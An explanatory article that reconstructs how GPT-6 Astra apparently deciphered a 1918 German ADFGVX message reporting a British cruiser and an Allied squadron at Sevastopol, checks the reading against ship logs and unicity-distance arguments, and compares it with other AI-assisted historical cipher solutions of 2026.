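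The German station that received the message may not have been able to read it either. If the sender used a key that was not yet in force, the receiver would have set out the columns for that day's key and got nonsense. Lasry says that, in general, neither the Allies nor the intended recipients could read wrongly encrypted messages. A receiving station could ask for a repeat, as in the message on page 132, but no request to repeat the Sevastopol message is known.

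## The published decipherment, step by step

prinz works out only one letter in full, the E that opens the message, and leaves the other 84 characters to the reader. One letter is enough to show the method, because the rest come out in the same way.

### Two works by Childs

For the keyword, prinz cites pages 214–215 of Childs's 1919 manuscript, *The History and Principles of German Military Ciphers, 1914–1918*. For the ciphertext, prinz cites only "pg. 217" without naming the source, which is the printed interception logs. Page 215 of those logs contains a day's radio traffic, so the page 215 cited for the keyword cannot be from them.

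prinz does not quote the two manuscript pages. The post therefore leaves open whether Childs gave TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG as the key to the columns, to the table or to both, and how he knew when it came into use.

### Numbering the columns

In the I HAVE A DREAM example, one keyword filled the table and another set the order of the columns. This message uses TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG for both.

prinz starts with the columns and writes that the word has to be "rearranged" alphabetically. The letters actually stay where they are and only receive numbers, like those of ROBIN. B is 1, C is 2, the three Es are 3, 4 and 5, and so on up to V, which is 19.

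The message has 170 symbols and the keyword has 19 letters, so the message fills eight rows and leaves 18 symbols for a ninth. The ninth row is one symbol short at its right-hand end, so the column under the keyword's final G has eight symbols and the other 18 columns have nine each.

The sender read the columns out in numerical order, so a column's position in the ciphertext depends on the lengths of the columns before it. T is number 16. The fifteen columns before it include the short G column, number 6, and hold 14 × 9 + 8 = 134 symbols, so T begins at symbol 135. R is number 13. The twelve columns before it also include G and hold 11 × 9 + 8 = 107 symbols, so R begins at symbol 108.

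These are the two positions that prinz gives. The same rule fixes the start of every other column:

| Keyword letter | Number | First symbol of the column |
|---|---|---|
| T | 16 | 135 |
| R | 13 | 108 |
| U | 17 | 144 |
| P | 11 | 90 |
| P | 12 | 99 |
| E | 3 | 19 |
| N | 9 | 72 |
| V | 19 | 162 |
| E | 4 | 28 |
| R | 14 | 117 |
| S | 15 | 126 |
| C | 2 | 10 |
| H | 7 | 54 |
| I | 8 | 63 |
| E | 5 | 37 |
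| B | 1 | 1 |
| U | 18 | 153 |
| N | 10 | 81 |
| G | 6 | 46 |

The short column under G is easy to overlook. If it were counted as having nine symbols, the T column would seem to begin at 136 and the R column at 109, so even the first pair would be wrong. The numbering of repeated letters also matters. If the Germans had numbered the two Rs from right to left, the column next to T would begin at symbol 117 instead of 108.

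### From symbols to letters

Symbol 135 of the ciphertext is A and symbol 108 is V. They sit side by side in the first row and form the pair AV, which stands for E, the letter in row A and column V of the substitution table.

prinz shows the table as a picture. In a table filled like the one for HOUSE, the keyword comes first, without its repeated letters, so the top row would read T, R, U, P, E, N. That puts E under V, as in prinz's example.

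The next pair comes from the columns under U and the first P, at symbols 144 and 90, and gives the I of EIN. The N comes from the columns under the second P and the first E, at symbols 99 and 19.

Because 19 is odd, one symbol is left over at the end of the first row. This symbol, at the top of the G column and number 46 in the ciphertext, pairs with the first symbol of the second row, number 136, under T. Together they make the tenth letter of the message, the C of ENGLISCHER. The second row therefore begins with the right half of a pair, the third row begins with a left half again, and the rows alternate this way to the end.

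The 170 symbols make 85 pairs, one for each character in the German text that prinz published, counting the Xs and digits. The message therefore needed none of the repairs that most of the messages solved in 2017 required.

### The German text and its repairs

Before anyone adds spaces, the text looks like this:

EINENGLISCHERKREUZEREINLIEGXSEWASTOPOLX
S4STENXEINGESCHWADERDERXALLIIERTENFOLGT26STENX

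Most of the deciphered text divides into ordinary German words without any changes. The table shows each part with the German the sender presumably meant and prinz's English translation. Brackets mark words that are missing from the message and that a reader has to supply.

| As deciphered | Presumably meant | prinz's English | What the translation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIN ENGLISCHER KREUZER | the same | AN ENGLISH CRUISER | nothing |
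| EINLIEG X | EINLIEF | ARRIVED | reads G as F |
| SEWASTOPOL X | (IN) SEWASTOPOL | AT SEVASTOPOL | adds "at" |
| S4STEN X | (AM) 24STEN | ON THE ?4TH | treats S as a lost digit, adds "on the" |
| EIN GESCHWADER DER X ALLIIERTEN | the same, without the X | AN ALLIED SQUADRON | ignores the X |
| FOLGT 26STEN X | FOLGT (AM) 26STEN | FOLLOWS ON THE 26TH | adds "on the" |

Of these changes, only those to EINLIEG and S4STEN correct errors. The missing prepositions are normal in a telegram. The phrase about the squadron literally means "a squadron of the Allies", which prinz shortens without changing the meaning.

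The five Xs in the plaintext are letters, and the sender enciphered each as a pair of symbols, like any other letter. They are unrelated to the symbol X in the ciphertext. The Xs after the two dates serve as full stops. The other three separate words, but the sender used them inconsistently, putting none between ENGLISCHER and KREUZER and one between DER and ALLIIERTEN, in the middle of a phrase.

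Other messages in the collection are just as uneven. In the one about two enemy divisions marching on Belgrade, an X follows the abbreviations FEINDL ("enemy") and DIV ("division") and marks the end of each statement, but most of the words run together.

**EINLIEG.** *Einlief* ("came into port") is the past tense of *einlaufen*. In an ordinary main clause the verb would split, as in "ein Kreuzer lief in Sewastopol ein". Writing it unsplit saves a word, which suits a telegram.

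EINLIEF needs only one changed letter and fits a date better than LIEGT ("lies"). LIEGT is also possible, since a ship can lie in port, but it would require adding a T and explaining the EIN before it.

**S4STEN.** The second date in the message, 26STEN, shows that the sender wrote dates as two digits followed by STEN. The "?4TH" in prinz's translation could be the 4th, 14th or 24th.

German grammar points to the 24th. Ordinal numbers up to nineteen end in *-ten* in this position, and those from twenty upwards end in *-sten*. The 4th would be *vierten* and the 14th *vierzehnten*, so only the 24th, *vierundzwanzigsten*, has the ending in the message. If the rest of S4STEN is correct, the missing digit must be a 2, as the log of HMS Canterbury also suggests.

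The two errors may have come about in different ways. If the whole table follows the HOUSE pattern, with the unused letters after the keyword and the digits at the end, then F is FG and G is FA. A single wrong symbol would therefore turn EINLIEF into EINLIEG. But S is DD and 2 is VV, so the other error would require both symbols to be wrong.

The two halves were also far apart in transmission, at symbols 148 and 94. One slip by the clerk seems more likely than two reception errors in the same character. Perhaps the clerk looked up the S of STEN too early and enciphered it in place of the 2.

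### A key twelve days too early

prinz dates the message to 27 November 1918, but the keyword came into use on 9 December. GPT-6 Astra's hypothesis, as prinz reports it, is that this mismatch is why the message had remained unsolved. The dates could have misled only someone who had already found the word in Childs's manuscript. The hypothesis also leaves the mismatch itself unexplained, and prinz writes that the reason for it "is unknown".

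The date of 9 December presumably comes from the same manuscript pages as the keyword, although prinz mentions it only when describing the model's hypothesis. That is an odd day for a new key. The eastern keys had changed every three days since 1 September, and under Berlin's order to reuse the November keys, one December period would run from the 7th to the 9th, with the next key due on the 10th. Either the Germans dropped the plan to reuse keys a day before the end of a period, or TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG belonged to a separate arrangement.

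The key also differs in form from those that Lasry recovered for September to early December. In those 14 tables, letters and digits follow no visible pattern, and none opens with a readable word. The table for 7–9 November, for example, begins P, R, M, Y, U, N, 3. A table built from TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG is simpler, and a clerk could write it out from memory.

#### Doubts about the date of the message

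The date of 27 November is also open to question. In the logs, page 187 has a message of 13 November and page 215 has one of 22 November, so those nine days take up about 28 pages. Page 217 is only two pages later, but prinz dates its message to 27 November, five days later. Traffic continued in between: Lasry's team read 26 ciphertexts in the key for 22–24 November and 33 in the key for 25–28 November, more than two pages could hold.

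The most likely explanation is that the logs are out of order here, as they often are elsewhere. But the message may also be a little older than prinz says. Log entries normally have two times, one that the German station sent in the unencrypted heading and one that the Allied operator noted on receiving the message. In an example from October, the time in the heading is 11.05 p.m. on the 6th, but the operator logged the message at 3.10 a.m. on the 7th. prinz does not say which of the two times the date of 27 November comes from.

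If the text is right, the message cannot be older than 24 November, when the cruiser arrived. A date of 24 or 25 November would explain FOLGT ("follows"), because the squadron would still have been on its way. But it would not resolve the problem with the key, because it would put the message even further from 9 December.

A much later date does not seem possible either. The logs end on 7 December, two days before the keyword came into use. A message sent after that would also have announced, in the present tense, a squadron that had arrived two weeks earlier.

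#### Irregular dates and keys elsewhere in the logs

Similar irregularities occur elsewhere in the same traffic. A message on page 73 of the logs is dated 8 November but appears on a sheet for 26 October. This 13-day gap is about as large as the one between the message deciphered with GPT-6 Astra and its keyword. When a reader asked in 2017 which date was right, Lasry could not say.

Messages filed under the same dates were not always in the same key. When Lasry first ran his program on all the messages filed under 1–3 November, it failed because they were in two different keys. It succeeded after he tried smaller groups in various combinations. His list also has two keys for 13–15 November, one with 20 columns and one with 16. The order of 13 November to monitor Russian and Polish radio traffic was in another key, probably one from the western series.

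The key of 16–18 November is the closest parallel, because it came back into use in December. Someone who knew only its December dates would find the November messages just as puzzling as this one. The interval does not match, however, because Berlin's order moved keys by 21 days, and 21 days before 9 December is 18 November, not the 27th.

These cases make it easier to believe that a message could be in a key that does not match its date, but they do not show how that happened here. The documented case of reuse involved an old key, whereas this message seems to use a key that was not yet in force.

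A clerk could have picked the wrong key by mistake only if the December key had already reached the station by late November. Such carelessness would not be surprising on the Black Sea. Childs found that clerks using another German system, which required shuffling the letters twice, sometimes shuffled them only once. This always happened at the smaller stations, including Sevastopol, and never in Berlin. However, prinz does not identify the station that sent this message.

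Alternatively, the clerk may have made no mistake, and the key may already have been in use somewhere in November. In that case, 9 December might be only the day from which Childs knew of it, or the day it came into general use.

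## Whether the reading is right

The best evidence that the key is right is the German text it produces. Anyone can test the key on the ciphertext alone, without knowing anything about Sevastopol. Even if the key is right, the sender may have been mistaken about the events, and checking that requires other records from November 1918. prinz offers the log of HMS Canterbury as the check on the solution, but the log is mainly evidence about the events.

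### Coherence and unicity distance

The keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG turns 170 symbols into 85 characters of German, of which only two are plainly wrong. The argument from coherence is that no wrong key would do this. This argument is stronger for longer texts, because a ciphertext that stands for only three letters could decrypt to EIN, DER or almost anything else, depending on the key.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, worked out how long a ciphertext must be before we can expect it to have only one sensible reading. He called that length the unicity distance.

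The calculation compares the number of possible keys with the rarity of sensible text. Both are measured in bits, where *n* bits stand for 2^*n* equally likely possibilities. The 19 columns can go in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1), or about 57 bits. The 36 characters can fill the table in 36! ways, or about 138 bits, which brings the total to about 195 bits.

If all 36 characters were equally likely at every point in a text, each would carry about 5.2 bits. In German, each carries roughly 1.5 bits, because the preceding letters usually narrow down the next one. For example, H nearly always follows SC. The difference of about 3.7 bits is the redundancy of the language, so a random string of *n* characters has a chance of around 2^(−3.7*n*) of being sensible German.

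Multiplying this chance by the number of keys gives the number of wrong keys that should produce sensible German by accident:

2^(195 − 3.7*n*)

This falls below one when *n* reaches 195 / 3.7, or about 53 characters. At 85 characters it is about 10^−36.

These are rough estimates, and the redundancy is the least certain part. A telegram with dates, missing prepositions and stray Xs is harder to predict than ordinary prose, and so less redundant. But 85 characters would be too few only if the redundancy were below 2.3 bits per character.

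Two other allowances make little difference. With 23 columns, the most in Lasry's list of keys, the total rises to 213 bits and the unicity distance to about 58 characters. Accepting a text with any two of its 85 characters wrong multiplies the number of acceptable texts by about four million, which adds another six characters and brings the distance to about 64.

A message longer than the unicity distance should have only one solution, but it may not be possible to find it. Fifty-three characters take up 106 symbols, while even the two-part message of 13 November, from which Lasry's program recovered a key in 2017, had about 350. The Sevastopol message is therefore probably too short for that program to solve but long enough to confirm a key found another way.

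### A keyword already on record

The figure of 53 characters assumes that a codebreaker can choose any column order and any table. Here a single word from Childs's manuscript fixes both, which leaves much less room for coincidence. Trying a million German words as keys would add only about 20 bits of choice, so by the same rule six characters of good German would be enough to identify the right word. In practice it might take ten, because the opening letters of a text are harder to predict than later ones. The message reaches that point before the end of ENGLISCHER, with 75 characters left.

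The word is also the kind of key that the Germans used elsewhere in 1918. Childs describes a cipher known as "Wilhelm", which a station at Nauen, outside Berlin, used with 30 keys in rotation. Codebreakers found that the keys were ordinary words and phrases of 10 to 18 letters, including KAMELTREIBER ("camel driver"), RADIERGUMMI ("rubber eraser") and SCHWIEGERVATER ("father-in-law"). These keys make a readable keyword less surprising, but Wilhelm was a different system from ADFGVX, so they do not explain why TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG looks so unlike the keys that Lasry recovered.

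Invention is a more realistic worry than chance, because a language model or a person can write plausible German that has nothing to do with a ciphertext. Coherence is evidence for the key only if the published text follows from the symbols, and prinz demonstrates this only for the opening E.

However, the method determines each of the other 84 characters from two specific symbols in a ciphertext published in 2000. If the text were invented, a reader could almost certainly discover this by checking the next few letters.

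### What the errors leave uncertain

EINLIEG and S4STEN are not evidence against the key, because a mistake in the key would have caused errors throughout the text. Swapping two columns, for instance, would put wrong symbols in nearly every row and spoil up to 18 characters. A letter in the wrong cell of the table would be wrong wherever it occurred, but G is right in ENGLISCHER, GESCHWADER and FOLGT, and S is right in six places besides the start of S4STEN.

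The digits are less certain than the letters because a wrong digit just produces another date, without the spoiled word that usually reveals a wrong letter. The 2, 4 and 6 each appear only once in the text, so they can't be checked against other occurrences.

If the table ends with the digits in order, as in Schmeh's example, 4 is XA and 6 is XF. An error in the second symbol of either pair would produce another digit between 4 and 9. The sender could have written 25STEN, and one wrong symbol would have turned it into 26STEN, which is equally good German. Coherence is therefore weakest as evidence for the dates, but these can be checked against the ship's log.

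### HMS Canterbury at Sevastopol

HMS Canterbury was a light cruiser of 3,750 tons with a crew of 368. It had fought at Jutland in 1916 and served in the North Sea before moving to the Mediterranean in 1918. A transcription of its log is online, with links to scans of the pages. These are the relevant entries:

| Date in November 1918 | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 23 | 1.05 p.m.: leaves Constantinople and heads up the Bosphorus |
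| 24 | 6.00 a.m.: sights land; 10.20 a.m.: secures to two buoys in Sevastopol harbour |
| 25 | 11.00 a.m.: lands parties to take charge of German ships, namely the battleship *Wolia*, submarines and the yacht *Loreley* |
| 26 | 11.30 a.m.: "Allied Squadron arrived" |
| 27 | cleaning, drill and training classes, with no arrivals |

The cruiser could reach the Black Sea because the Ottoman Empire had stopped fighting. *1919* (2024), a history published by Cambridge University Press, dates the armistice with the Ottomans to 30 October. Admiral Somerset Gough-Calthorpe, the British naval commander in the Mediterranean, concluded it at Mudros, an island base off the Dardanelles. Minesweepers then began to clear the straits. Canterbury entered the Dardanelles on 12 November, a day after the armistice with Germany, and spent most of the next ten days at Ismid, east of Constantinople.

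German troops had been in Crimea since April 1918, according to *How France appropriated the Imperial Russian Black Sea Fleet* (2026), an article on a website about Nicholas II. The log lists the *Wolia*, a Russian battleship formerly named *Imperator Aleksandr III*, among the German ships. The Royal Australian Navy's *RAN in Southern Russia 1918-20* describes a confused situation ashore, with stray German and Austro-Hungarian units alongside White Russian and Bolshevik forces. Germans still on the coast had good reason to report the arrival of a British cruiser.

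Other accounts agree with the log about the 26th. According to the Australian history, the destroyers *Parramatta* and *Swan* entered the Black Sea on the 25th as part of a larger Allied force and were at anchor off Sevastopol the next day. *Diary November 26, 1918*, a day-by-day chronicle of the war, also places the fleet there that day, to take the surrender of four U-boats, and reports that 500 Royal Marines landed.

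#### Calthorpe's orders

The strongest support for the report comes from the orders for the voyage, which Calthorpe signed on 24 November aboard his flagship, HMS Superb. A copy is in the Australian War Memorial's *Papers of Cyril John Percy Hill*. The Allied squadron was to leave Constantinople on the morning of the 25th, with five battleships, two cruisers and nine destroyers from the British, French, Italian and Greek navies. Canterbury, HMS Northesk and the French destroyer *Bisson* had left for Sevastopol on the 23rd, according to the orders. A submarine and another British ship, HMS Adamant, were to follow on the 24th and meet the fleet off the Crimean coast at 7 a.m. Greenwich time on the 26th.

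The German message has the same sequence, a British cruiser first and an Allied squadron two days later. The orders also make it fairly certain which cruiser the message refers to, because the only other British cruiser they list, HMS Skirmisher, sailed with the squadron.

The voyage was public knowledge by the end of the month. warshipsresearch's blog post *allied squadron sent to ukraine* (2016) summarises an item in the Dutch newspaper *Leeuwarder Courant* of 27 November. The item, sent from Paris the day before, reported that a squadron under Calthorpe had sailed for Sevastopol on the 25th. It gave the same numbers of battleships, cruisers and destroyers as the orders, and mentioned that a cruiser, two destroyers and a submarine had gone ahead.

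#### What the log adds

The log supports reading the damaged date as the 24th. The German grammatical ending *-sten* already points to that reading, but the log is evidence that does not depend on the spelling of a garbled word. The log also supports the 4 and the 6, which the rest of the German text cannot confirm.

In November, the ending *-sten* limits each date to the eleven days from the 20th to the 30th. Two dates chosen at random from that range would both match the log about once in 120 tries. The match is therefore weaker evidence than the figures for the key, but it bears on the characters that the argument from coherence does not settle.

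The log does not help in choosing how to repair EINLIEG. Canterbury came into port on the 24th and then stayed at Sevastopol until 8 December, so both EINLIEF ("came into port") and LIEGT ("lies") would be true. The log also does not identify the sender, since it contains nothing about German radio traffic and the squadron's voyage was reported in the newspapers.

The log cannot rule out an invented text either, because it was already public when GPT-6 Astra worked on the message. Anyone who knew the log's contents could have written a German sentence to fit them, and only the ciphertext can rule this out.

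### The Kerch message of 22 November

Another message in the same logs shows that a correct key can produce a doubtful report. A German station sent the message on page 215 on the evening of 22 November, and Norbert partly read it in 2017. The key he used had already worked on 26 other ciphertexts, so there is little doubt that it is correct.

The text is full of gaps, but several phrases are fairly clear. Norbert made out Kerch, an Entente fleet and two divisions. Max Baertl, another reader, filled in more of the text, and in his version the fleet was bringing two divisions of New Zealand, English and French troops.

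If the message does say this, the report was probably a rumour or an exaggeration. On 22 November Canterbury was still travelling from Ismid to Constantinople. Calthorpe's orders two days later list warships bound for Sevastopol but no troop transports, and the 500 marines who landed there on the 26th were far fewer than two divisions. The senders may have confused a planned landing with one under way, or the 2017 readers may have filled some gaps wrongly.

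The Kerch message still gives context for the Sevastopol one. Germans in the region were reporting Allied naval movements towards Crimea that same week, in the same cipher and in a similar clipped style, with Xs between many words. A message about a cruiser and a squadron fits well with this traffic.

The Kerch text may also help to explain S4STEN. Before Norbert corrected it, the text contained S4N, followed by another S4 and an unreadable character. He suggested that both might stand for 24N, perhaps meaning 24 November. If he was right, an S replaced a 2 before a 4 in both messages.

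The two messages used different tables. In the table for the Kerch message, S is DA and 2 is AV, so again both symbols would have to be wrong. Bad reception is unlikely to have produced the same substitution both times, whereas a clerk who misread a handwritten 2 as an S would make this mistake with any table. That would be a simpler explanation than a clerk looking up the S of STEN too early. But 24N was only a guess, and an odd one for a message sent on the 22nd, unless it referred to something still to come.

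### A squadron that had already arrived

The present tense of FOLGT ("follows") remains odd, since according to the log the squadron was already at Sevastopol on the morning of the 26th, a day before the date prinz gives for the message.

Calthorpe's orders suggest an explanation, because they show that the Allies had fixed the date in advance. They also required Canterbury to prepare the harbour by marking each battleship's buoys with its national flag and, where possible, arranging berths for the destroyers. Germans in Sevastopol could easily have learned on the 24th or 25th that a squadron was due on the 26th, and someone writing a report then would naturally have used the present tense.

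The text may then have waited a day or two for transmission, or the Allies may have intercepted a later relay of it. Relays were common on these routes. In one of Childs's examples from July 1918, Berlin sent a message to Tiflis by way of Nikolayev, which Lasry calls the main relay station. An operator relaying an old message would not have changed the tense. No earlier transmission of the Sevastopol message is known, so this remains a guess. But late news was not unusual that week. The Dutch newspaper of the 27th still reported that the squadron was on its way.

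Such a delay would not explain the keyword, which, by prinz's account, came into use only on 9 December. Родина reported on 7 October 2026 that historians still had no explanation for the mismatch. The mismatch is weak evidence against the key, since Childs's date may be wrong or incomplete. It would be much harder to explain how a wrong key could produce 85 characters of German about events that took place.

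### The state of independent checking

No specialist, including Lasry and Schmeh, is known to have published a check of the decipherment. The Enigma solution of the same week, by contrast, had Weierud's confirmation from the start. The one reader comment visible under prinz's post, from 18 September, offers congratulations but does not mention trying the key. Tech Times UK repeats the match with the naval records but describes no attempt to decipher the message again.

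This matters less than it would for a claim that only an expert could assess. Testing a published key takes no codebreaking skill, and most of the material is easy to get:

| What to check | Where to look | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The German text | The pictures of the ciphertext, the table and the numbered keyword in prinz's post | Whether the key really produces the published text |
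| The ciphertext | Page 217 of the printed interception logs | Whether the 170 symbols are the ones the Allies wrote down in 1918 |
| The keyword | Pages 214–215 of Childs's 1919 manuscript | Whether the word was on record, and what Childs wrote about its dates |
| The events | Canterbury's log and Calthorpe's orders | Whether a cruiser and a squadron arrived on the 24th and 26th |
| The sender and the date | The heading above the message in the interception logs | Which stations were involved, and when the Germans sent the message |

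Checking the German text is most important and takes only a pencil and a grid of 19 columns. A reader can also test the explanation of the errors. For example, the G of EINLIEG comes from symbols 39 and 3 of the ciphertext. If the table follows the usual pattern, these should be F and A, and symbol 3 would have to be G for the word to read EINLIEF.

The argument for the key does not depend on the unpublished manuscript, which is the hardest item to consult. Even if TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG appeared nowhere in Childs's papers, 85 characters would be more than enough to confirm the key, provided that they follow from the symbols. The manuscript matters more for explaining the date of 9 December and for judging how the model got the word.

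Lasry identified ASO and RKI as call signs of the station at Sevastopol. If the message's heading gives either as the sender, the report came from the port where the cruiser lay. The heading should also show whether 27 November was the date the message was sent or only the date it was intercepted.

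## What the model did, compared with other old ciphers read in 2026

To read an old encrypted message, someone has to choose it, copy its symbols correctly, search for sources, find or recover the key, write any software the search needs, repair errors and check the result. A person can do some of these tasks and an AI model the rest. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a 2026 case study of encrypted postcards, similarly divides ChatGPT's work into two tasks. The first is transcribing and interpreting the picture of a postcard, and the second is deciphering the transcribed text.

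### What prinz documented

For the Sevastopol message, prinz credits GPT-6 Astra with the solution and the historical check, but the post contains no prompts, logs or running time. Most of the individual tasks are therefore only partly documented:

| Task | What the post contains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the message | A link to Schmeh's list of unsolved ciphers | Whether prinz or the model picked this message |
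| Copying the ciphertext | A picture of the 170 symbols | Whether the model read the picture or received typed text |
| Finding sources | A page reference to Childs's manuscript | How the model came across the manuscript or the word |
| Finding the key | The keyword that the model used | How many other keys it tried first |
| Writing software | Nothing | Whether the model wrote a program at all |
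| Repairing errors | The German with its errors, and a corrected translation | Whether prinz or the model made the corrections |
| Checking the result | Two pages of HMS Canterbury's log | Whether prinz asked for a check |

The missing information about software matters least, since a person can decipher the message with a pencil once the key is known.

How the model got the keyword matters most. The known copies of Childs's manuscript are in libraries and a museum, so the model did useful archival work if it tracked down a scan or a quotation from the right pages. If prinz supplied the pages, prinz did that work. The model may also have learned the word in training, from a text that quotes the manuscript.

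The number of keys the model tried would show what part the dates played in its search. If it collected every key it could find and ran them all on every unread message, as Lasry's team did with its own keys, it would have found the match without considering the dates and noticed only afterwards that the keyword was twelve days early. Or it may have seen the mismatch first and judged the keyword worth trying anyway, which would have taken more insight. prinz mentions the dates only as the model's explanation for why nobody had solved the message, which fits both versions.

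In describing the historical check, prinz writes that the model "felt compelled" to verify its work, which suggests that prinz had not asked it to. Without the prompt, however, it is impossible to tell whether the check was spontaneous or followed a general instruction to verify the answer.

prinz also did not mention whether GPT-6 Astra had tried the other unread messages in the set, which had more than a dozen in all. Solving the only message attempted would be stronger evidence of the model's reliability than solving one of a dozen. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed the same gap in an OpenAI announcement that August, which gave the cost of each of ten solved problems but not the number of problems on which OpenAI had spent as much without success.

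### The Enigma message MVUEH

Much more is known about how GPT-6 Astra read MVUEH, the Enigma message it solved the same week. A radio station with the call sign 2ny sent the message to the quartermaster of the SS division Totenkopf on 10 July 1941. The division's station logged it as number 172 at 5.30 p.m.

An Enigma key specifies which wheels go into the machine and in what order, how the rings on the wheels are set, and which letters a plugboard swaps. IT之家 puts the number of possible settings at about 159 quintillion. Messages sent on the same day normally shared a key, so finding the key to one usually made the rest readable, but MVUEH was an exception. In 2017 Alex Shovkoplyas deciphered the next message in the log, SIPVX, and found that its plug connections and ring setting differed from those of the daily key. His key did not decipher MVUEH either, because even the wheels were different,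 as the solution later showed.

According to Weierud, Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unbroken Enigma messages on the Crypto Cellar Research website. The model compared them and selected MVUEH as the most promising. It also flagged a possible link between MVUEH's text and that of SIPVX, in which the place name Rosenow appears twice in a row.

After trying many other approaches, the model guessed that the plaintext contained ROSENOW ROSENOW, a kind of guess codebreakers call a crib. It wrote an Enigma simulator and a program that did the job of a Bombe, the machine British codebreakers used in the Second World War to search for Enigma keys. The search produced the key and the plaintext.

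The model's hypothesis about SIPVX was correct. The two plaintexts are almost identical, although MVUEH has 82 letters and SIPVX has 94. The sender of MVUEH left a letter out of *Bitte* ("please") and signed once instead of twice.

Weierud suggests two reasons why earlier attempts may have failed. The available transcription of the ciphertext contained several errors, and the Enigma's left-hand wheel turned at the 72nd letter. That wheel rarely moves during a message, and a message is harder to break when it does.

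GPT-6 Astra chose MVUEH as its target and built its own tools, but prinz does not report that either happened with the Sevastopol message. Both solutions depended on linking a message to something already on record, a deciphered text in one case and a keyword in the other.

#### How independently the model worked

Weierud wrote that the model broke the message "entirely on its own", but IT之家 reported that the AI did not do it alone. In its account, Leffer, a product development coach at the financial information company Bloomberg, set the goals and decided which approach to take next, using GPT-6 Astra and several specialised AI agents as tools.

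Both accounts could describe the same sessions. Leffer may have given one broad instruction, then approved or redirected the work as it went along. The full logs would settle the question, but Weierud said in a comment under Schneier's post that only Leffer has them.

Weierud's confirmation of the solution is much firmer than his description of how the model reached it. He could test the key himself, and he saw immediately that it was right. But he had to rely on Leffer and the logs he had seen to judge how independently the model had worked.

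Those logs contain good evidence that the model can do research. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra traced the messages to two volumes in the German federal archives and gave their file references. The references were correct and do not appear on the website of Weierud, who had spent several weeks on the same files himself. He doubts that the references helped with the break and does not know how the model found them. But the same model found these obscure archival sources in the week of prinz's announcement, which makes it more plausible that it found Childs's keyword without help.

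Reports also differ on how long the work took. Weierud says two days, while IT之家 says the model worked for about ten hours at a setting called "Extra High". The two days may include time between sessions. The spelling of Leffer's name also varies. Weierud's page has "Leffer", but IT之家 and Weierud's own comment under Schneier's post have "Leffen".

Leffer published the code, the search data and a working simulator, so other people can repeat the main steps of the search. IT之家 cautions that these files cannot prove the solution is the only possible one, but another is very unlikely. The 159 quintillion settings amount to about 67 bits, and German written in 26 letters has a redundancy of roughly 3.2 bits per letter. By the calculation used for the Sevastopol message, a little over 20 letters should be enough to identify the key, and MVUEH has 68 besides the 14 in the crib.

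### A second Enigma message and a letter to Marmont

News of the MVUEH solution prompted another attempt within days. Weierud reported under Schneier's post that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had helped break a second message from his website on 20 September. This message, FMNGI, dates from 31 July 1941 and has only 63 letters. The crib was HARTJENSTEIN, a very common signature in this traffic, with an X on either side.

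People seem to have contributed more here. Kurfürst (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra a Claude Opus 5 rozluštily dvě zprávy ze stroje Enigma*, a Czech report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch, says that Claude received more hints from a person, whereas GPT-6 Astra chose and broke its message itself. Weierud's description of the second message as broken "with the help of" Claude also suggests this. According to Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026), seven Enigma messages remained unbroken after these two solutions. That number presumably refers to a particular collection, since no complete list of surviving Enigma traffic exists.

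The third case, a letter from 1809, is more than a century older. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, wrote it in cipher to Marshal Auguste de Marmont, who was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from any other French troops. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Carter Church, an AI engineer at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and the model finished deciphering the letter six hours later. Church announced the result on 30 September 2026.

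The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP news agency report, adds that the letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the solution and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo to verify it. Tomokiyo is a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. Church also released the key and a decoder.

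Church told Live Science that a solution of this kind is "mechanically testable", because a wrong key would almost never produce a coherent text that fits the history. The same argument supports the Sevastopol reading.

#### Prompts and false solutions

The prompt can affect both which message a model chooses and how good the result is. An author at Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had tried for months to get models to solve an important unsolved cipher, without a verified success. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to solve one. The author encouraged the model to read about the hardest mathematical problems it had solved and told it that a cipher should be easy in comparison. The author also instructed it to avoid ciphers that had already been solved or could support many plausible answers.

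The last restriction guards against a common problem. Jim Sanborn made the Kryptos sculpture at CIA headquarters, and one of its four encrypted passages, 97 characters long, is still unsolved. According to Tomokiyo's blog, Cryptiana (2026), the number of supposed solutions sent to Sanborn rose to tens of thousands because people submitted meaningless AI-generated texts, and he started charging $50 to discourage them. A claimed solution from a model is therefore worth little until someone tests the key.

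The Sevastopol message would have met the Vals AI author's conditions fairly well, but whether anyone gave GPT-6 Astra similar ones is unknown.

### How much the 1918 result counts for

The result is modest as codebreaking. The keyword was on record, and trying it produces the German text without any further insight. Lasry's team had done harder work on the same collection without a language model, recovering its keys from the messages themselves. By this standard MVUEH is a far greater achievement, and prinz was fair to call the Sevastopol result "minor".

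The message was too short to recover the key from the ciphertext alone, so a solution had to come from documents. That took research skill, because somebody had to know that an unpublished manuscript of 1919 contained a keyword, try the word on a message with the wrong date, and then look for a ship's log to test the result.

In February 2026 Tomokiyo reported that a human codebreaker, Sergey Ryabov, had reconstructed a cipher used by Charles de Danzay, a sixteenth-century French ambassador to Denmark. The undeciphered passage in a 1574 letter may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Ryabov found a 1578 letter with a decipherment written in the margin.

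The comparison with Ryabov holds only if GPT-6 Astra found the keyword itself. If it did, the research deserves more credit than the decryption. If prinz gave it the keyword, the model mainly applied a known key correctly and found the log.

"What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told AFP about his own success, and the same may be true here. Many old ciphers go unattended because historians have more important problems, even though traditional methods could solve them. The Sevastopol message was one of these neglected ciphers, and its contents were unlikely to change anyone's view of the war. A model that will search through old books for hours can succeed with such a message without being a better codebreaker than Lasry.

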